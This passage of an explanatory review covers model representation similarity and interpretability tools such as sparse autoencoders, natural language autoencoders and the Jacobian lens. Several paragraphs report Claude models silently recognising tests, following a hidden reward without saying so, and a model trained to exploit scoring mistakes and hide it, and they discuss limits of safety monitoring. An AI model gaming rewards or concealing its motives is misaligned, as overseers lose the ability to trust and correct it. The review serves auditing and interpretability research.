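The distances agree much less. Paris and Tokyo are fairly close in A but are the farthest pair in B, while Lille and Osaka are the farthest pair in A but fairly close in B. From top to bottom, the distances rank 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 in A and 1, 2, 6, 4, 5, 3 in B. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 20, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 20)/(6 × 35) = 0.43. With one number per item, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, here 0.55. A claim that two models have similar geometry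 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. On this view, text and photographs are different shadows of the same world, and models that predict either well enough will recover the same underlying structure.

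To test this, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They ran the pictures through vision models and the captions through language models, then compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. Language models that predicted text better also agreed better with the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1. The researchers left open whether 0.16 counts as strong.

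They suggest several pressures towards convergence. Fewer internal arrangements work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best arrangement, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world made up of separate events, in which a camera and a writer each record every event without losing anything. Certain models learn to tell which records occur close together in time. At their optimum, the dot product of the vectors for records a and b is

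f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

The logarithm measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Lossless recording doesn't change how often events occur together, so the picture model and the text model have the same dot products, and hence the same geometry.

Huh and colleagues accept that real captions lose information, and they expect this loss to limit how closely the two kinds of model can agree. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, also object that plenty of writing doesn't record observations of the world.

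### From agreement to grounding

If the hypothesis is right, it partly answers the Chinese dictionary problem. Someone who knew only how words relate to each other, and separately how pictures relate to each other, could match the two patterns to work out which word goes with which picture. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues that did this without any paired examples. The method assigned pictures to the correct class out of ten 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Huh and colleagues conclude that language models would achieve "some notion of grounding" in the visual domain even without training on pictures paired with text.

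Two models can share a structure that doesn't match the world. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in English, that its Portuguese counterpart has the same neighbours, and that pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters. There are no dragons, so the shared structure must come from what people write and draw. They accept that models share structure but treat its accuracy as a separate question.

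Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem that applies even to representations of things that exist. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs and also, in poor light, for horses. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what makes this state represent dogs, so that its response to a horse is a mistake, rather than "dogs or badly lit horses", so that it is never mistaken. A second model with the same pattern of responses would score as perfectly aligned with the first, but the score wouldn't settle what the state represents in either model. Landau and Keren think that answering Fodor's question requires looking at what the rest of the system does with the state.

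Models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and lists overlapping training data among the possible causes.

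Reading activations doesn't remove the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained probes to tell true claims from false ones in 15 open models. If two probes accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If probes on two models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.28, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for probes, both are wrong 3.5% of the time. Errors in the models' written answers had a correlation of 0.25, so the probes' errors were no more independent than those of the written answers. Probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate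 than the written answers.

These error studies don't measure geometry, but they show that separately built models can be wrong in the same way, and researchers can't tell from a similarity score whether two models share a mistake or a truth. For that, they need to compare the models with something outside both, such as a known map, and they can do so using a measure called Dirichlet energy. They can also apply the similarity measures to agents trained to act, which learn from more than human-made records.

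### Scores that rise by chance

Larger models may also get higher similarity scores for a purely statistical reason. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

A model's width, the number of dimensions in its representations, can inflate CKA. A CKA table includes each item's dot product with itself. When there are many more dimensions than items, these products are much larger than all the others in both models, so even two tables of random numbers look alike. Two independent sets of noise, each with d dimensions and n items, have an expected CKA of roughly d/(d + n), which is 0.8 for 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 items. Width hardly affects mutual nearest neighbours, because their chance score for k neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width.

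Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers match, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 have 768 pairs of layers that could produce a high score, and deeper models have more.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by measuring how high the score gets when there is nothing to find:

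1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, using the same shuffle at every layer. The activations stay the same, but any real correspondence is gone.
3. Compute the highest score again.
4. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, add the real score to the list, and take the list's 95th percentile as the threshold t.
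5. Report the calibrated score, (score − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if the real score is below the threshold.

For instance, with a threshold of 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1 as long as the threshold is below 1. The four cities show why the shuffle matters for any measure. Of the 24 ways to reassign model B's positions to the cities, 8 keep Paris with Lille and Tokyo with Osaka. A third of all shuffles therefore reach the perfect nearest-neighbour score of 1, so that score is no evidence that the two models are related.

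Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as the original study. The correlation between CKA and how well the language models predict text fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and calibrated CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models matched in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart they are. The researchers propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on local neighbourhoods, with little evidence that they converge on a global layout.

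### Local neighbourhoods or relations in general

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) accepted the calibration but disputed this conclusion. Nearest-neighbour measures differ from CKA in two ways. They are local rather than global, and they ignore distances, whereas CKA depends on numerical values. Comparing the two therefore can't show which difference matters.

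They therefore built a global measure that uses only the ranking of distances, not their sizes. For each model, they go through all pairs of items from closest to furthest and link each pair that earlier links don't already connect. This produces a minimum spanning tree, which connects all n items with n − 1 links. The score is the share of these links that appear in both models' trees. In the example, both trees link Paris with Lille and Tokyo with Osaka. Model A's tree then joins the two countries by linking Paris with Tokyo, and model B's by linking Lille with Osaka, so the trees share two of their three links.

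After calibration, tree overlap was significant for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size, as neighbour agreement did. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length:

weight = exp( −|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ )

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. Paris and Lille are 3 apart in A and 2 apart in B, which gives a weight of 0.67 at τ = 1 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. For the real models, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35% at τ = 0.1, and both fell below 6% at τ = 0.01. The weights can only lower a score, so some fall is inevitable. The rise with model size also flattened out at both scales, which is more informative.

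Both papers find that models converge on which items are related, but much less, if at all, on the distances between items. Gröger and colleagues say that this convergence is confined to local neighbourhoods, while You and colleagues say that it extends to the structure connecting the whole set.

Tree overlap is not very independent of neighbour agreement, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. The correlation of 0.97 between the two measures across the 204 pairs is therefore unsurprising. The tree results show that the failure of CKA is not enough to rule out global convergence, but they are weaker evidence that such convergence exists.

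### How fine the agreement is

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether the surviving agreement is local. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may just be the other vehicles. Among millions, its neighbours in a vision model can be cars in the same pose, while the neighbours of its caption in a language model are captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million and still compared ten neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of its size, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model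 thus share broad categories but order the items within them differently.

Poor captions could explain part of the gap. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that a model's representation of one caption mixes information about the scene with peculiarities of that caption, and that most studies don't correct for this. But when Koepke and colleagues tried detailed captions of up to 500 words, the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words, and agreement remained well below that between two vision models.

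They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on the Wikipedia data when ranked by reasoning and knowledge tests. In November, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) recovered the trend in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* by using cleaner captions written by people. Language models' agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and at 0.59 after a language model had cut the captions to a tenth of their length. It did not correlate significantly with their scores on a mathematics test. On these captions, vision and language models reached a neighbour score above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

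Herbst and colleagues again used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, so their result concerns the broad categories that Koepke and colleagues agree are shared. The result supports the view that better language models group things more as vision models do, at least for knowledge that pictures can also convey. It doesn't show that a model trained on text could tell two similar cars apart as a vision model does.

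## Reading activations without choosing the property first

A similarity score doesn't show what two models have in common, and a probe detects only a property that someone thought to look for. People who audit a new model often don't know what to look for, so they want a method that describes in words what the activations contain, without being given a property first. Several methods now do this. Their output is easy to read, so readers can easily forget to ask how they would know whether it describes the activation correctly.

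### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of numbers z, one for each direction, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and a direction together with its entry in z is called a feature. Training minimises the average over many activations of

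‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the entries of z, which penalizes using many features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the largest entries.

Suppose the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The activation equals three times the first direction plus four times the second, and it also equals five times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the two-feature description and 5λ for the one-feature description, so training favours the single feature. This preference is based on the idea of superposition, that a model has many directions available and uses only a few at a time. But if the model in this example actually combined two properties, the SAE would still represent them as one feature.

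In practice, the lists of features are long. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for a small Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers collect the passages on which each feature is most active and ask a language model to describe what they share. To score the label, they give a language model passages with some tokens marked and ask it to judge from the label which markings match the feature's activity. A good score is evidence that the label predicts when the feature is active, but not that the model under study learned the feature or uses it.

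### Good labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of several language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the label scores for the randomised versions overlapped with those for the trained model. Labels for the random networks can still be accurate. Their features mostly respond to one token or a few, and "active on this word" can correctly describe such a feature because even a random network passes on which word it received. In the trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, but the usual scores don't reflect this difference.

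Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In some versions they fixed the directions or the encoder at random values, and in another they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. These versions scored close to normal SAEs for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), picking out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and making targeted edits to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). The limited version is less random than it sounds, since a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. Even so, a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

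They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

Training the same SAE twice also gives different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under both seeds.

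Korznikov and colleagues also cite evidence that SAEs do badly on practical tasks, including a 2025 report by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and got better results from ordinary linear probes than from SAEs. That comparison is fair for someone who already knows what to detect, but the main attraction of SAEs is that they may reveal something nobody was looking for.

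*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence of SAEs. It estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns and contribute little. Unstable features also tend to lie in the same subspaces from one seed to the next, so SAEs that disagree on individual features may still be picking out the same real structure in the activations.

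The features still have to be labelled, and features with similar top examples can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features, from a method closely related to SAEs, that both respond to the word "green" and have similar top examples. When a prompt asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mattered for the numerical codes that represent green on web pages. The team then made ten groups of similar-looking features, each containing only one feature that affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the top examples, and 0.355 when also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into.

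As of 2026, few of these results support treating an SAE's features as a list of what the model represents. Paulo and Belrose call them a "pragmatically useful decomposition", which seems about right. A label is a reasonable first guess at what a feature does, and a researcher can test the guess by changing the feature.

### Asking another model

Researchers can train a language model to read activations, as an alternative to labelling directions. An activation oracle takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them, such as "What language is this text in?" Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They trained their oracles to answer questions with known answers, perform classification tasks and predict the text around an activation. They hoped the oracles would also handle questions unlike any in training.

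An oracle can answer correctly without revealing much about the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could infer the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) achieved strong results on a common test without any access to the model's internals, and found that descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge rather than that of the model being described. If an oracle's answer includes the fact that Paris is on the Seine, that fact may come from the oracle's own weights.

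In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to reconstruct the source text from an activation and a second, frozen model to answer questions from the reconstruction. Readers can inspect the reconstruction to see where an answer came from, which makes errors about the input easier to catch. However, an answer drawn from reconstructed text gives little evidence of what the model that produced the activation was doing with that text.

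Another problem is that asking an oracle a question, such as whether a model suspects a test, reveals what the researcher has in mind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. In one case, they asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

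### Natural language autoencoders

The tool that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release does without the question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives a single activation h, inserted into a fixed prompt where a token's embedding would go, and writes a description z.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector, AR(z).
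3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error further.

The loss is the average squared error,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

and the usual score, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), is the R² of the rebuilt activations.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be in English, and in early experiments some verbalisers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages, which brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Further training with the reconstruction reward, and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, raises it to 0.6–0.8. For the summaries, they asked Claude to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each passage, so when a description reads like a report of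 someone's thoughts, some of that style comes from the prompt.

To test whether better reconstruction makes descriptions more informative, the researchers chose cases where they knew what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that could be inferred from the conversation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. A language model reading the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so they are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that an NLA reveals anything hidden.

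In a harder test, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions evidently contain information that the model can't readily state. But the verbaliser is a retrained copy of Qwen3-8B, so it may have drawn some of the conclusions itself.

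### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began and suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples in the data. This is unusually good corroboration because the training data exist independently of the NLA's output.

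In another test, the researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before the tool replied. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features affect one another and the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The graph also relies on interpreted features, but the method is different and is tied to this particular answer.

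The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change too. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit didn't mention any particular number to output, so the result is hard to explain as simply promoting a word. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

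The best-known finding is that the model sometimes recognises a test without saying so. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. They counted 26% of transcripts as aware on a well-known set of programming problems, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in conversations with real users.

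No one can check directly what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed as expected. It was generally higher on evaluations than in real use. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. It rose when they added a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted it. This last check shows that the verbaliser can detect the direction, but not that an ordinary description reflects a belief. Together, the three results make it likely that the measure responds to something real. But the 26% figure doesn't measure how often the model thinks it is being tested, because counting more tokens would raise it, and in a blackmail scenario the NLA missed some transcripts in which the model had written that it suspected a test.

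Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit mistakes in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Automated auditors with an NLA identified this motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools, including SAEs. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already contained information about the motive. This weakens the result as evidence that the descriptions were read from the activations, though a correct lead is still useful to an auditor.

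### Fluent and false

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. When Opus 4.6 was working on a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Anyone with the transcript can catch that error, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is harder to catch because it could be just as fluent and there is no transcript of the reasoning to check it against.

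Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Given a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA gave three different real names, all wrong. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

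The 76–93% figure probably overstates how much of the descriptions is false of the activations. If a model plans to end a line with "rabbit" and the description mentions the plan, a judge who sees only the text so far would count this correct claim as unsupported. But this does not explain the three wrong names. Better reconstruction also did not make the claims more truthful in either study. Unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved in the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, and stayed roughly constant in those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

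Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, because a description only has to contain enough information to identify the activation, and a false description can do that. For example, a museum porter asked to fetch "the sad queen by the window" may bring the right painting even though it shows a duchess. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. The descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, and Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

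The mathematics shows that a true statement can also go unrewarded. NLAs rescale every activation to length 1. If μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit a description z, the smallest expected error the reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average is zero, so the expected error is 2. The true description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is also zero, so the error is still 2. Lek and colleagues changed the reward to account for all the activations that fit a description, not just their average. The descriptions remained about as useful, and the number of unsupported claims grew less during training.

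Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether false statements are penalised in practice. He took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions produced by a released NLA, changed each to a false alternative and measured whether reconstruction got worse. Reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2% of them. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is higher, but reconstruction clearly depended much more on the general topic than on names and details. In small artificial settings where he knew the exact contents, the verbaliser and reconstructor also developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that a second, separately trained reconstructor could not use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in Claude's NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, and found little sign of any.

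They advise trusting themes more than details, and trusting claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Both rules work better than chance for claims about the input text, but they have not been able to test the rules on claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor most wants. The same limit applies to a remedy from Bazzani and Mossing, who rewarded statements that a language model could verify and penalised those it could refute. Doing this briefly at the end of training made checkable claims considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague. They also found that longer training made the descriptions less useful on some tests, including one on the methods behind mental arithmetic, even as reconstruction kept improving.

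A description can also be accurate without explaining the model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether activation-reading tools help predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. NLAs and the other tools tested did not improve predictions over reading the transcript. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

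### Words a model is poised to say

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that leaves less room for invention, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens lists single words and has no second model to write sentences. For each layer, it measures how a small change to the residual stream there would change the stream after the last layer:

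J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

Each entry of this table is a rate. If raising one number at the middle layer by 0.01 raises another number at the end by 0.02, the entry is 2. The average runs over 1,000 prompts, and over all pairs of a position t and the same or a later position t′. To read an activation h, one multiplies it by J, rescales the result and scores every token with the model's usual final matrix:

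scores = W · norm(J h)

These scores take account of what later layers usually do, including their effects on later words, which a provisional prediction from a middle layer does not. If "spider" gets a high score, the activation contains a direction that on average makes the model more likely to write "spider", now or later. The label's meaning is therefore part of the calculation, but the researchers still had to test whether the model was using the concept of a spider in a particular case.

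They gave Claude the fragment "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At middle layers, the lens output included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the model's answer went from 8 to 6. Over 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out how many legs it has. This would be harder to explain if the swap worked only because the "ant" direction has some "6" mixed into it.

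The lens can show several steps of a longer calculation. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing anything else, and the lens ranked 21, 42 and 49 first at successively later layers. A separate experiment that replaced activations at different depths confirmed the order.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these word directions to a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for information that many brain processes can use at once and that a person can report. Their comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities with the human version. One piece of evidence for the comparison is that the same replacement can work across different tasks. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's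 answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. But across 16 such tasks with countries, months, animals and numbers, the standard replacement worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and it worked worst for numbers.

Another experiment compared the lens with ordinary probes. The researchers built a direction for each unspoken step by subtracting averages, then split it into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the change from re-entering the lens directions at later layers. So most of what a probe picks up about a concept may have little to do with how the model reasons with it.

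The lens also misses most of the activation, since the word directions never account for more than 10% of the variance in the residual stream. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. The lens only covers concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" has to appear as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and some lists make no sense.

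The words that appear in the lens don't always match the information the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the language the model named, but when continuing the text, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. When the model had to break lines at a consistent width, it tracked the number of characters well enough to break them in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens until someone asked for the count. The researchers see a risk for safety monitoring, because a model that has practised some form of misbehaviour often enough might carry it out automatically, without any of the relevant words appearing in the lens.

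## Interventions: testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

Probes, labels and written descriptions show what a person can get out of a model's activations. To find out whether the model uses the same information, researchers change the activations during a run and see what happens to the output. They did this when they replaced spider with ant in Claude's activations, and when they amplified the Golden Gate Bridge direction.

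### Three ways to edit an activation

Most interventions erase a property, add it, or replace its value with one from another run. In the formulas below, h is the activation before the edit and h′ the activation after it. The columns of U are orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace being edited, so UUᵀh is the part of h that lies in that subspace.

Erasing sets the readings in the subspace to their average and leaves everything else alone:

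h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − m)

where m is the average activation over many inputs. In the earlier example, the activation (3, 4) had a reading of 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the average reading is 2, erasing subtracts three times the direction and gives (1.2, 1.6). If the model then fails at a task, it needed something in that subspace.

However, erasing any subspace can do some damage, and the model may hold copies of the information elsewhere. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, address both problems in a study of grids that models infer from a prompt. After each erasure they train a new probe on what remains and erase again, and they compare the damage with that from erasing random subspaces of the same size. An erasure that changes nothing is still only weak evidence that the model did not use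 the information, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for the loss.

Adding a direction, also known as steering, is simpler:

h′ = h + αv

Adding αv, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, changes the activation (3, 4) to (6, 8) and doubles its reading to 10. This tests whether more of the property changes the output. But a large α can push activations to values they never take in normal use, and the model's response to those values may reveal little about how it normally works.

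Swapping takes the value from a second run. If b is the activation in the base run, which the researcher edits, and s the activation in the source run, then

h′ = b + UUᵀ(s − b)

With b = (4, −3) and s = (3, 4), swapping along (0.6, 0.8) gives (7, 1). The reading along that direction is now 5, as in the source run, and the reading at right angles is unchanged from the base run. When U spans the whole space, h′ is simply s. Researchers call this kind of swap activation patching or an interchange intervention. Its advantage is that the model computed the new value itself, but the model might never produce that combination of old and new values.

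### Editing the board in an Othello model

The best-known interventions on a world model use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as E3, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain this accuracy.

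Finding the legal moves requires knowing whose disc is on each square. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network, while the best probe with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong. They concluded that the model encodes the board non-linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then found that the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. The first linear probes therefore failed because of their labels, even though the model does encode the board linearly.

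Both teams then edited the model's internal representation of the board. Suppose A4 is empty, B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds one of the player's own. A4 is a legal move because a disc there would trap the one on B4. If an edit turns B4 into the player's own disc, A4 should stop being legal unless a disc there would also trap an opponent's disc along another line, and moves elsewhere may become legal.

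Li and colleagues used their non-linear probe to make the edit:

h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h

L measures how far the probe's output is from the intended board. Training a probe reduces L by changing the probe's weights, but here the probe stays fixed and the activation changes in small steps until the probe's output matches the new board. Nanda and colleagues instead added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer. In each test, the researchers listed the moves the model gave the highest probability and counted how many were illegal on the edited board, plus how many legal moves were missing from the list.

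| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear probe, boards that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Non-linear probe, boards that cannot occur | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a direction to change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a direction to empty a square | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that the model uses the board. The impossible boards matter most because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the model can't have learned which moves go with them. The effect of an edit also has to depend on the other discs. Changing B4 makes A4 illegal in one position and makes a different move legal in another, so a direction that only promoted or suppressed particular moves wouldn't give such low error rates over a thousand positions.

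The edits are weaker evidence of where in the network the model uses the board. Li and colleagues had to repeat each edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also used unedited information and partly restored the original board.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models of different designs, including versions of Llama and Qwen, also learned the board layout when trained on Othello.

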